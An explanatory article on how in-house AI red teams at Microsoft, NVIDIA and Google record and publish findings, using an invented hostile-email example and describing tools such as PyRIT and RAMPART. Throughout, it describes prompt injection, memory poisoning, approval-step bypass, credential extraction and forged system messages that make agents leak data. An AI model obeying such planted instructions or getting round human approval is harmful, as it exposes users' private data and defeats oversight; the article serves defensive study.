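# What in-house AI red teams publish and what they withhold

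## What an in-house red team records and who sees it

An in-house AI red team is a group of employees who attack their own company's AI systems to find weaknesses before anyone hostile does. The name dates from the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviet side and a blue team the American one. A few decades ago, people in computer security began using it for those who try to break or misuse a technology so that its makers can fix it, and AI developers then adopted it. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, initially with security specialists. The team later joined forces with researchers who studied harmful and biased output, and added a linguist and a neuroscientist, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature on Microsoft's news site.

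An in-house red team produces findings about how a product fails. Each finding describes one weakness that a tester has demonstrated, with the steps that show it. Bryan (2024), presenting the Microsoft team's work at a security conference, counted about 100 systems tested and "100s of findings" in a single year. Outsiders see part of that output, and which part depends on the developer and the kind of document it publishes.

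"Red teaming" is a loose term, so a reader learns very little from being told only that a company red-teamed its model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed about the adversarial methods but knew of no established best practice. People also use the term for finding out what a model is capable of, which is a rather different task.

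Contracted specialists, crowdworkers paid by the task, and independent researchers do similar work from outside the company. The independent researchers report flaws for a reward, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes the company using both an internal team and bug bounties. Employees usually have better access and more time than outsiders, but they answer to the company that wants to ship the product. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) think this conflict of interest means an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to block one.

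Red teaming differs from benchmark testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, so it yields a rate that anyone can compare across models, but only for problems somebody thought of in advance. Red teamers improvise their tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's best-known paper on the subject, describes the aim as going beyond model-level safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole products. The results show that something can go wrong, but not how often it does. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

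### A hostile email

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises new mail and can send messages. A stranger sends the customer an email that ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest invoice and forward it to an outside address. When the customer asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives the request and the stranger's text as one stream of words, and it may follow the stranger's instruction.

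This is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads and meant to make the system act for the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a trusted prompt. They call the email version "indirect" because the attacker controls something the system reads but never types into the system. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, and writes an input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a convincing fraud letter.

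Safeguards are the defences a company adds around the model, separate from the model's training. For the email assistant, they might include a filter that scans incoming messages and a rule that the customer must confirm before the assistant sends anything to a new address. A system card is the document a developer releases with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It might include the success rate of attacks like the stranger's.

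### From test to publication

The finding that follows is invented, but the steps come from what companies and practitioners have described.

A tester writes five versions of the hostile email and runs each ten times because, as Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* explains, language models are probabilistic and the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In six of the 50 runs, the assistant forwards the invoice. The tester logs the date, an identifier for each input and output, the text of the email and a screenshot, which is roughly what Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises. The same guide suggests a shared spreadsheet so that testers can borrow one another's ideas. At this point, nobody outside the red team has seen the records.

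The red team then writes a report. Microsoft recommends sending "key stakeholders" a short one at regular intervals, with the top issues, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round. It also asks the writer to warn readers against treating individual examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. The red team has therefore already selected what to highlight to colleagues before the company considers publication. A product manager who reads only the summary learns that the assistant can leak an invoice, but doesn't learn about the 44 runs in which it worked correctly.

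At Microsoft, Ray reports, the finding then goes to a measurement team, which evaluates how much of a threat it poses, and after that to other groups that deal with it. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams build the fixes. This separation keeps the red team independent of the people whose work it attacks, but it also spreads the information across teams. The red team has the hostile emails, the measurement team has the rates, and the product team knows what it changed and which risks it accepted.

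Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found a different arrangement at other companies. They interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found that the same person often handled both attack and repair. One interviewee described designing the tests, simulating the attacks, writing the report and sending suggested improvements to other departments. Another, at an outsourcing firm, produced fake weather-disaster stories in a test. Leadership at first liked them as material for social media promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop because, in the tester's words, "They want the blue team to win." Companies can evidently drop a finding at the report stage, leaving no fix or retest to publish.

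Even at Microsoft, the central team does only part of the testing. It takes the highest-risk systems, and product teams also test their own, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. A review is not the same as a red-team operation, and Bryan's figure of 100 systems is from two years earlier. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide enough to suggest that product teams hold the records of much of the testing, and the central team's publications may not reflect it.

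In the invoice example, the product team adds a mail filter and a confirmation step, and someone reruns the original five emails. The attack now fails in all 50 runs. Companies have begun to automate this kind of retesting. IT Brief UK describes RAMPART, a Microsoft tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. The tester then acts as an adaptive attacker would, rewriting the email until it gets past the filter. In two of 100 runs the assistant prepares the forbidden message, and only the customer's refusal to confirm would stop it. The company decides that this is acceptable and ships the assistant. Microsoft describes a similar real case for Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on the web. It says staff mapped the prompt injection risks, red-teamed realistic attacks, added several layers of mitigation and launched the feature as a preview.

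The company may now publish nothing, or it may use the finding in one of several ways.

- A lessons paper generalises from many operations without reporting each one.
- A case study gives a short account of one operation, often with the product unnamed.
- A taxonomy sorts the kinds of failure that testers have met.
- An open-source tool or an attack dataset lets outsiders run similar tests themselves.
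- A system card reports tests on a particular model.
- A vulnerability notice describes one specific flaw, often after coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately first and publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes.

Results also reach the public through the press. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) covered tests of a product that Meta had not released.

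### Ten items in a full record

If someone gathered everything that the various teams know about the hostile email, the record would have ten entries.

| Item | Entry for the hostile email |
|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | Email assistant, second release, with the name and date of the model inside it |
| 2. Safeguards in place | None beyond the model's own training |
| 3. Method | Hidden text in an incoming email; five versions, written by hand |
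| 4. Number of attempts | 50, ten for each version |
| 5. Success rate | 6 of 50 runs; 3 of 5 versions worked at least once |
| 6. Severity | High: a stranger can obtain private documents and needs only an email address |
| 7. Effort spent | One tester, two days |
| 8. Fix | Mail filter; customer confirms before anything goes to a new address |
| 9. Result of the retest | Original emails: 0 of 50. Rewritten emails: 2 of 100 |
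| 10. What remains unfixed | The model still obeys some hidden instructions, and the last defence is the customer's attention |

Success rates are the easiest of these to misread. The attack worked in 12% of runs, but three of the five versions worked at least once, so a company that counts versions instead of runs would report 60% for the same test. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without its denominator, cannot tell whether the product resists the attack fairly well or is very vulnerable to it.

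The number of attempts also matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 12% per attempt, ten emails give the stranger a 72% chance of getting the invoice. Sending ten emails takes almost no effort, so the single-attempt figure badly understates the danger for this product. It would understate the danger less if each attempt took a skilled person a week to set up, so effort belongs in the record too.

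Even if a retest produces no successes in 50 independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to the same five emails. The rewritten emails got through twice, which a retest of only the original five would have missed.

Recording the version and safeguards tested helps readers judge whether the results apply to a product customers might be using. Microsoft tells testers to state which endpoint (point of access to the system) they tested, and to consider testing again on the production version if they used another. Models and filters change often, and CSET describes red-team results as a snapshot under specific conditions. A 12% rate from a build without a mail filter may not apply to any product on sale.

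Severity is a judgement, though companies have tried to make it consistent. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI vulnerabilities, which its security staff use to sort incoming reports, along with how easy a flaw is to exploit. The hostile email seems to fit the category Microsoft calls inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes the model's response to a single request without altering the model.

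A question bank by Feffer and colleagues supports most of these items. They drew it up after examining six red-teaming exercises and about 100 research papers and finding no standard for what a red team should report. The questions for before the exercise cover which version of the model the team will test, which guardrails it already has, what threat the team has in mind, what would count as success and who will be on the team. The questions for during the exercise cover the testers' resources, instructions, access and methods. The questions for afterwards cover how much time, computing power and money the exercise used, how successful it was, what measures will reduce the risks, who is in charge of those measures and how anyone will evaluate whether they work.

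The bank does not cover the count of attempts, the severity grade or the statement of what remains unfixed. Customers would probably want the last of these most. Feffer and colleagues make a related complaint that companies gave few specifics about their mitigations, which often made it hard to tell whether they had dealt with a risk sufficiently.

Two of their questions are about the reports. The first is who will have access to them, when and why. The second is how the developer justifies withholding or delaying certain details. The second seems especially useful, because a developer can keep details secret and still explain why. The email company could reasonably decline to print the rewritten message that beats its filter, but still say that it had left the message out and that it still works. Readers would then know that an open problem existed. If the company said nothing, they couldn't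 tell whether it had fixed the flaw, accepted it or never found it.

Feffer and colleagues offer the bank as a starting point, not as finished guidelines. They want reports to name the significant risk areas that a team knowingly left untested. The ten items cannot cover this because they describe single findings, while the bank covers whole exercises. A developer could publish a complete record of every finding and still leave its customers unaware that nobody had tested, say, the assistant's calendar.

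## Lessons papers, case studies and taxonomies

During the first wave of chatbots, developers varied a lot in how much they published about red teaming. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON that covered various models. The public saw examples of harmful output from three of the six. Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks from one exercise, while the reports on GPT-4 and Gopher printed only some examples. When developers withheld specifics, they tended to call them "too sensitive".

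Reporting on costs was patchy too. Reports on crowdworker exercises usually gave some figures, such as hourly pay, and each task took about 30 to 50 minutes. Expert teams seem to have had far more time and computing power, but developers didn't disclose what those teams cost. Two reports did mention six or seven months of testing before release. None of the six gave a complete cost. Feffer and colleagues found this hard to justify, since a budget is much less useful to an attacker than a working attack. Publishing the budget would also tell outside groups whether they could afford to do the same work.

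All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. This doesn't show that red teams had no power to stop a launch, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a model that a company quietly shelved after a bad test would be unlikely to appear in them. The finding that half of the exercises shared examples probably overstates how much the industry disclosed at the time, since exercises that nobody wrote about could not enter the sample. The figures are also out of date. Some system cards now include detailed attack success rates, which none of the publications below does for a product on sale.

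### Eighty operations and five case studies

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* appeared in January 2025 and covers the team's work since 2021. By October 2024, the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. One chart divides the products by type, broadly into models and the systems built around them, such as copilots and plugins. Another shows the share of each year's operations that looked for security flaws and the share that looked for harmful content. The paper gives no other statistics about the programme as a whole, such as the number of findings, a breakdown by severity or the share fixed, though Bryan's conference talk had given a rough figure of "100s of findings".

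The rest of the paper consists of eight lessons, five case studies and a scheme for describing attacks. The scheme covers the system, the person the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. The testers imitate ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident as well as attackers, and the team thinks the same harmful output is probably worse when nobody was trying to get it.

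The five case studies follow this scheme, so they are easy to compare with the ten-item record for the hostile email.

| Case study | System, as described | Numbers | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions written on an image | "Vision language model" | None | Model "often complied" | None reported |
| 2. Automated phone scam | "State-of-the-art LLM" | None | A working demonstration | None reported |
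| 3. User in distress | "LLM-based chatbot" | None | None reported | None reported |
| 4. Gender bias in pictures | "Text-to-image generator" | 50 images per prompt | Four sample images | None reported |
| 5. Malicious video file | "GenAI application" | None | Possible access to internal resources | Component updated and isolated |

These publications cover method best. In the first case, testers wrote malicious instructions on top of an image and sent it to a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model often complied, though it usually refused the same kind of request when it arrived as text. A defender can use that comparison without any rates, because it identifies images as the less protected input. But "often" and "usually" don't show how large the gap is, which a company would want to know when deciding whether to switch off image uploads.

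In the scam case, the team wrote a prompt that told the model nobody would be harmed, added some persuasion tactics, and connected the model to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. This showed that someone could build a scamming system from available parts. The paper lists the impact as a user falling victim to a scam, but it reports no trial in which the system tried to fool anyone, so it doesn't establish how well the system would work.

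In the third case, testers held long conversations in the role of someone who was grieving, asking for mental health advice or expressing an intent to harm themselves. The paper describes the guidelines that the team was writing with psychologists and doctors for judging the replies, but it doesn't describe the replies or report any results.

The fourth is the most frustrating because the team made a proper measurement but did not publish the tally. It wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the gender of the people by hand. Fifty images are enough to estimate a share to within about 14 percentage points, so the team could have distinguished an even split from 90% women among the secretaries. It published only four images for one prompt, which it described as representative, and readers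 have to trust that they are.

Only the video case reports a fix. The application processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media component. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server send requests to internal machines the attacker could not reach directly (server-side request forgery). The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Even this case gives no severity grade and reports no retest.

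The fixed flaw is the one that has least to do with AI, which is probably not a coincidence. Updating a component is a definite step that a company can report in a sentence. The authors contrast conventional security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade, with harmful content. A tester who has found one harmful response may not know how often it recurs, why it happened or whether everyone would agree that it was harmful. The authors also leave scoring on standard test sets to partner teams.

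These are decent reasons for a lessons paper to contain few rates, but they don't explain why it leaves out the total number of findings, or the tally in the gender-bias case, which the team had already counted. The authors write that automation with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack tool, helps them estimate how likely a failure is, so some of these numbers presumably exist.

The paper only briefly mentions an attack more serious than most of the five. Testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and then used the script to extract private user data. The paper doesn't name the product, say when the attack took place or describe a fix.

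### Which products get names

The paper names some of the models the team tested, Microsoft's own Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 language models. The larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which the authors say may also make them easier to jailbreak. Microsoft put Phi-3 through several rounds of attack and repair. The team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over "surprisingly well" from English, the only language of the final training stage. The authors give no numbers for this either, but they do say that languages with less training data still need to be checked, which is the kind of admission about untested areas that Feffer and colleagues had wanted. The results for these named models are mostly flattering or neutral, whereas the case studies with embarrassing results leave out the names.

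The same team was less guarded in an earlier talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), at BlueHat India, a Microsoft security conference. The talk was to cover lessons from finding vulnerabilities in "flagship" systems, which the abstract lists as Bing Copilot, Security Copilot, M365 Copilot, GPT-4, DALL-E and the Phi series. The abstract mentions credentials in Copilot source code, and a jailbreak that led to code execution in Code Interpreter, a feature that lets a model write and run programs. The team also planned to show how a simple jailbreak could delete tables from a production database with Copilot turned on. None of these examples is among the paper's five case studies.

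The abstract is also blunter on other points. The paper says larger models may be more susceptible to jailbreaks, while the abstract says the team found smaller ones more immune. According to the abstract, PyRIT saved close to 160 hours of manual probing, but its automatic scorer "frequently broke" on tests for harmful content. The paper gives no such figure for effort, and says automatic scoring works well on simple tasks and less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine.

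The abstract is still limited evidence, because it gives no fixes, dates or success rates. "Copilot" is a brand that covers many products, so a reader can't tell which one had credentials in its source code, or whether anyone outside Microsoft could have obtained them. But the abstract does show that the team was willing to name products in some findings at a conference, which makes it harder to believe that naming a product is always too dangerous. Microsoft may have fixed those flaws by then, or the abstract may have gone through a lighter review than a paper with 26 authors, but the two documents don't show which explanation is right.

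Red teams' papers are more likely to name a product when the flaw was found by someone outside the company that makes it. The one security flaw that the lessons paper attributes to Microsoft Copilot by name, a way of reconstructing encrypted replies from the length of their pieces, was found by outside researchers. The red team at NVIDIA, the chipmaker, doesn't name the internal agents it tests (an agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as answer questions). But NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) names OpenAI's coding agent Codex, prints the attack and the test configuration, and gives a dated account of the disclosure. OpenAI decided to change nothing, reasoning that the attacker would already need to have compromised the victim's software, and NVIDIA's team calls that assessment fair. Readers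 therefore learn whether a competitor's product was fixed and what risk remains. The number of attempts is missing, but the record is much fuller than what Microsoft's or NVIDIA's red team gives for its own company's products.

### From a forecast to a year of operations

In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues on Microsoft's team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, which lists 27 ways agents can fail. It separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates "novel" failures, which can occur only with agents, from "existing" ones, which occur in other AI systems but become more serious when the system can act. One novel security failure is an attacker sneaking a false "security agent" into a group of cooperating agents. A novel safety failure is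 a calendar assistant favouring American users' working hours when it schedules global meetings.

These examples are invented scenarios, and the taxonomy doesn't mark which failure modes the team had seen in a real product. Microsoft's announcement lists three sources for the taxonomy, beginning with internal red teaming of the company's own agents, followed by review by colleagues and interviews with outside practitioners. But a year later, the same team described that first version as "largely forward-looking". Both descriptions can be true, but a reader in 2025 who assumed all 27 entries were observed failures would have been wrong about an unknown number of them.

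Bryan and colleagues include one case study that gives the number of attempts as well as successes, and it closely resembles the hostile email. They built an email assistant using GPT-4o and common open-source components, with a long-term memory and the ability to decide for itself what to remember. The first email it received was a harmless-looking question about software documentation, with an added request to quietly forward all future replies about code to an outside address. The testers then sent ordinary emails, ten of which concerned internal code and needed a reply. In four of the ten, the assistant retrieved the planted instruction and forwarded the correspondence.

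The attack failed six times because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the testers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check, the attack worked more than 80% of the time, roughly double the earlier rate. A developer might well make the same change to improve the assistant. Emails on other subjects went through normally, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

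This is easily the best of Microsoft's case studies when judged against the ten-item record. It names the underlying model and gives the full text of an attack email, the number of test emails, the success rate and an explanation of the failures. It proposes two defences, requiring outside approval before the assistant stores a memory and checking memories before the assistant uses them, but reports no test of either. It reports enough for readers to calculate that, with only ten emails, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The team built the assistant as a demonstration, so no customers used it and no sales depended on the result.

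In June 2026, the team revised the taxonomy after 12 months of testing deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories:

- Supply chain compromise, in which a plugin or tool description from a third party contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect what the agent is working towards.
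- Trust escalation between agents, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have and the coordinating agent fails to check.
- Visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example with text too small for a person to read.
- Session contamination, in which material planted early in a long session skews later steps.
- Abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools.
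- Disclosure of the agent's design, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks a person for approval.

The team exploited ways around that approval step more consistently than any other failure, "at very high frequency". Some testers wore users down with repeated requests. Others divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In "several engagements", they went from an outside input to serious results, such as stolen data, without any human involvement after the agent had started. The email company in the invented example relied on a customer clicking "confirm" as its last defence, so this finding is a concern for anyone who shipped a similar product.

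Poisoned memories and hidden instructions in outside content came up "at high frequency", often together. Before many of the highest-impact attacks, testers got the system to disclose its design, often just by asking. The team also reports that the year's findings confirmed some of the earlier predictions and falsified others. The announcement doesn't say which ones failed, even though a company that had built its testing around the 2025 list could save time by dropping those entries.

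The announcement gives figures for the wider industry but none for the team's own year of operations, not even the number of engagements. It reports that an audit of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, and in 2025 the public catalogue of security flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software.

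Members of the same team and Microsoft's security researchers later published a post on a related supply-chain problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data and model files can turn coding agents against their users.

### "Very high frequency" of what?

Suppose a red team carries out 20 engagements in a year. Ten of the products have an approval step, and testers get around it in nine. They also try hiding instructions in a document or email in all 20 engagements, and this works in 12.

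| Attack | Engagements where tried | Successes | Share of tries | Share of all 20 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around approval | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% |
| Hidden instructions | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% |

The approval bypass is more frequent by share of tries, but the hidden instructions are more frequent by share of engagements. A company whose product has an approval step should care about the 90%, while an insurer with a portfolio of different agents might care more about the last column. Microsoft doesn't specify in its announcement which measure "very high frequency" refers to.

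Repeated attempts within an engagement also make the results harder to interpret. A trick that fails 98 times out of 100 would still succeed at least once in about 87% of engagements if it were tried 100 times in each. "Several" is similarly hard to interpret without the total number of engagements. Four out of 12 would mean that a third of the tested systems could cause a disaster without a human there to stop it, but four out of 200 would be 2%.

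Even a proper rate would probably not carry over to an ordinary customer-service agent, because Microsoft's central team takes on the highest-risk systems. But it would let readers compare one year with the next. If the 2027 update also reports "high frequency" for hidden instructions, nobody outside will know whether the rate fell from 90% to 55% or stayed the same.

Microsoft's written account alone is enough to refute the claim that an approval step makes agents safe, because it describes several successes against deployed systems and one would be sufficient. Readers can also be fairly confident that the team considers approval bypass a common problem, since its members have no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own company's products. But readers can't conclude that a particular Microsoft product is vulnerable today, or estimate how likely an attack on their own agent is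 to succeed.

### Google and NVIDIA

NVIDIA's red team writes in much the same way. In an October 2025 post, NVIDIA reported that the team had assessed "dozens" of AI applications over several years, and listed the three most significant problems. These were running model-written code without proper isolation, poor control over who could read or write the documents a model consults, and displaying links or images that could carry private data to an attacker's server. An outside researcher had publicised the last problem in mid-2023, and the team was still finding it. NVIDIA doesn't say in the post how often the team found it or whether it had become less common.

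NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, covers "multiple" agents over six months. The team lists four failures it typically saw "when an agent proved exploitable": agents that respond to people who shouldn't have access, tools that let an agent run any code, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys stored in plain text where the agent can reach them. The team doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many of those proved exploitable.

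The post is better on defences, because the testers explain what got in their way. The evidence is qualitative, but a defender can learn from it what a control achieves and what it leaves open. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Where a product restricted outgoing connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself and cope with refusals, filters and restarted sessions. This made them slower and less reliable, but they could often still get credentials out through the chat window. One method was to stage a series of errors and then pretend to discover that the secrets were involved in the cause, at which point the agent revealed them. Instructions telling the model to behave safely, and second models that check the first, were weaker defences and routinely failed.

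NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists 16 posts from December 2024 to July 2026. Most cover attack techniques and defensive designs, so these two surveys of the team's own assessments are a small part of its output.

Google's red team publishes even less about its products. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, explain how the team works. Testers first define an attacker's abilities and goals, and they may target only systems that Google's parent company fully owns and manages. They attack synthetic accounts they have set up and never touch real customer data. They also keep a detailed log of every exercise, which helps defenders tell a test from a real attack and later lets both sides compare what the defenders caught with what they missed. The results become "attack narratives" for the relevant teams inside the company. The post doesn't include any of these narratives.

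Five months later, Fabian (2026) published *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*. He expects ransomware groups to adopt AI agents sooner than spies do, because they care more about volume than precision, and he advises red teams to build their own attack agents one module at a time. The advice is useful for someone who runs a red team, but the paper contains no findings from Google's own products.

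The nearest thing to a case study under Google's name comes from Mandiant, its security consultancy, whose testers attack clients' systems. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes an unnamed bank's chatbot that had not yet gone live. The application sent the chat history back to its server in a form that users could edit. The testers inserted fake "system" messages, which the model treated as genuine, and could then make unauthorised changes to accounts. Daniels and Muneer recommend cryptographic signatures so that the server can detect an altered history, but they don't report whether the bank added them. As with Microsoft's memory experiment, the mechanism is clear enough for other developers to check for the same flaw, and the system is not one of the company's own products.

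### What defenders can use

The missing numbers may matter less to someone building an agent than to a customer choosing between two agents. A builder mostly needs to know what to test, and the publications cover that quite well.

The email company's red team tested hidden instructions in a single message. The 2026 taxonomy would give its testers several more things to try. They could ask the assistant which actions need confirmation, since Microsoft's testers often got that kind of information just by asking. They could plant something in a morning email and see whether it affects a reply in the afternoon. They could split the forwarding of an invoice into small steps, none of which triggers an approval request, or generate so many approval requests that a tired customer approves everything. Microsoft recommends making session contamination, design disclosure, goal hijacking and visual attacks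 mandatory tests for any agent that handles production data or is exposed to the outside world.

The lessons papers also help teams decide what to skip, which can save a lot of effort at a small company with few testers and little time. Microsoft's red team advises against testing small models with instructions in elaborate encodings, because a model that can't read the encoding can't follow the instruction. The team also found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, which take a lot of computation and usually require access to the model's internals.

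Priorities are harder to apply to other systems. The BlueHat abstract gives the most prominence to traditional security failures, NVIDIA puts access control first, and Microsoft's 2026 update singles out the approval step. Each may be right for the systems that team tested. Most of the agents in NVIDIA's examples worked in workplace chat, where the question of who may talk to them comes up immediately. But without knowing how many systems of each kind the teams examined, a reader can't tell whether the rankings conflict or just describe different products.

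The lessons paper advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that private information in the input may be repeated in the output. Available defences reduce this risk without eliminating it, according to the paper. Microsoft has in effect published the last item of the ten-item record, what remains unfixed, for language models as a class. But a customer of a particular Copilot can't learn from the paper which attacks work on it.

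The shared vocabulary is also useful in practice. Microsoft calls the hostile email a cross-domain prompt injection attack, or XPIA, while most others call it indirect prompt injection. The 2025 taxonomy states that the terms are interchangeable. Where it can, the team also matches its attack descriptions to MITRE's public catalogues of hacking techniques, so that a bank's security staff, for example, can file AI findings with their other security findings.

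Microsoft lists the standardisation of findings as an open question and invites other teams to adapt its scheme. Teams that do should add fields to the case-study template for the number of attempts, the success rate, the fix and the retest. Without these, another company could complete the template and leave its readers with the same gaps.

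## Open-source tools and attack datasets

A company can share some of its red team's knowledge by releasing open-source software, without describing any product the team has tested. Microsoft published an early tool of this kind, Counterfit, in 2021, and PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Toolkit) in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. Anthropic instead released the attacks from one of its exercises. OpenAI built an automated attacker and published results from it in some detail, but did not release the tool itself.

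### How PyRIT works

PyRIT automates the repetitive part of an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from an industry body that writes security guidance, describes its parts. For something like the hostile email, they would work as follows:

1. The tester sets an objective, such as getting the assistant to send the invoice to an outside address.
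2. A dataset supplies the prompts. It can be a fixed list, such as the five hostile emails, or a program that generates new ones.
3. Converters rewrite each prompt, for example by translating it or encoding it as a string of letters and digits. A filter that recognises the English sentence may miss the converted one.
4. PyRIT sends the rewritten prompt to the target, which is the model or application under test.
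5. A scorer judges the reply. It is often another language model, which answers a yes-or-no question about the reply or grades it from 1 to 5.

PyRIT can send each prompt once, or it can use a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and writes the next message until the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches its limit. PyRIT saves every prompt and reply in a database. Testing five emails with four converters, ten times per combination, would take 200 attempts. This would take a person about a week by hand, but PyRIT can automate it.

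The scorer's accuracy matters a lot at this scale because nobody reads every reply. If an attack works 2% of the time, and the scorer catches every success but also flags 5% of the harmless replies, the measured success rate will be about 7%, more than three times the true rate. Microsoft's team reported trouble with its own scorer in the BlueHat abstract.

PyRIT also needs an expert to run it. Many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so the tester has to find an attacker model that will. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that the quality of both the attacks and the scores varies with the models the tester picks.

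### What Microsoft keeps

PyRIT's code is public under a permissive licence, including its converters, attack strategies and scorers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's team hopes that other organisations will use PyRIT to find weaknesses in their own systems. But users have to supply most of the attack content themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance found no official, curated library of attack patterns in PyRIT, so new users don't start with whatever prompt sets Microsoft's testers have built up over the years. Microsoft also keeps the settings that connect PyRIT to an unreleased Copilot and the database of that Copilot's replies. The database is the most interesting omission because it would contain the method, the number of attempts and the scores.

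Even the number of operations is unclear. *PyRIT* (October 2024), the paper that introduced the tool to researchers, reports that the team had used it in more than 100 red-teaming operations, including work on Copilots and the Phi-3 models. The lessons paper reports just over 80 operations in total by the same month, covering more than 100 products. The team can't have used PyRIT in more operations than it ran, so one of the figures is probably a count of products rather than operations.

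Releasing a tool therefore reveals almost nothing about how the company's own products perform. PyRIT's public code would look the same whether a Copilot had failed half the tests or passed them all. The release is still useful because other people can use the tool to test that Copilot, but they start without the company's results.

### Replies and actions

The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT is limited in testing agents because it was built when most AI products only produced text. It evaluates the model's text but can't detect which tools an agent uses. If an attack made an email assistant forward an invoice, and the assistant then replied with a normal summary of the morning's mail, a scorer reading the reply would record a failed attack. The scorer would also be wrong if the assistant claimed to have forwarded the invoice but hadn't, because it would record a success.

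The Alliance graded PyRIT's coverage at 80% for testing how agents respond to hostile prompts, but 40% for checking what the whole system does. It found no support for tracking an agent's internal state, such as whether a false memory persists, or for testing several agents working together. PyRIT can hold long conversations but has no built-in way to detect whether an agent's behaviour drifts during one. Testers can fill some of these gaps by building their own connection between PyRIT and the agent's logs.

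These gaps overlap with the failures that Microsoft's red team reported in its 2026 taxonomy, including poisoned memories, contaminated sessions and agents that trust other agents too readily. An outsider with only PyRIT would therefore struggle to reproduce some of the team's most important findings.

### RAMPART and Clarity

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, published in May 2026 a few weeks before the Alliance's evaluation, offers a partial answer in two open-source tools for engineers who are still building an agent. Microsoft is unusually frank about why it built RAMPART. It says an attack that works on one product will often work on another with minor changes, but the lessons "tend to stay locked inside individual engagement reports".

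RAMPART turns such a lesson into an automatic test. An engineer at the email company would write a small adapter to connect RAMPART to the assistant. The adapter stays in the product team's own code. The engineer would then write a test that plants the hostile email and checks whether the assistant tries to send anything to an outside address. RAMPART examines the tools an agent uses and the effects of its actions, as well as its words. The test can run every time someone changes the code, so it can catch a later update that brings the flaw back. Microsoft's documentation lists only one type of attack, the cross-prompt injection used in the hostile email, but Microsoft promises more.

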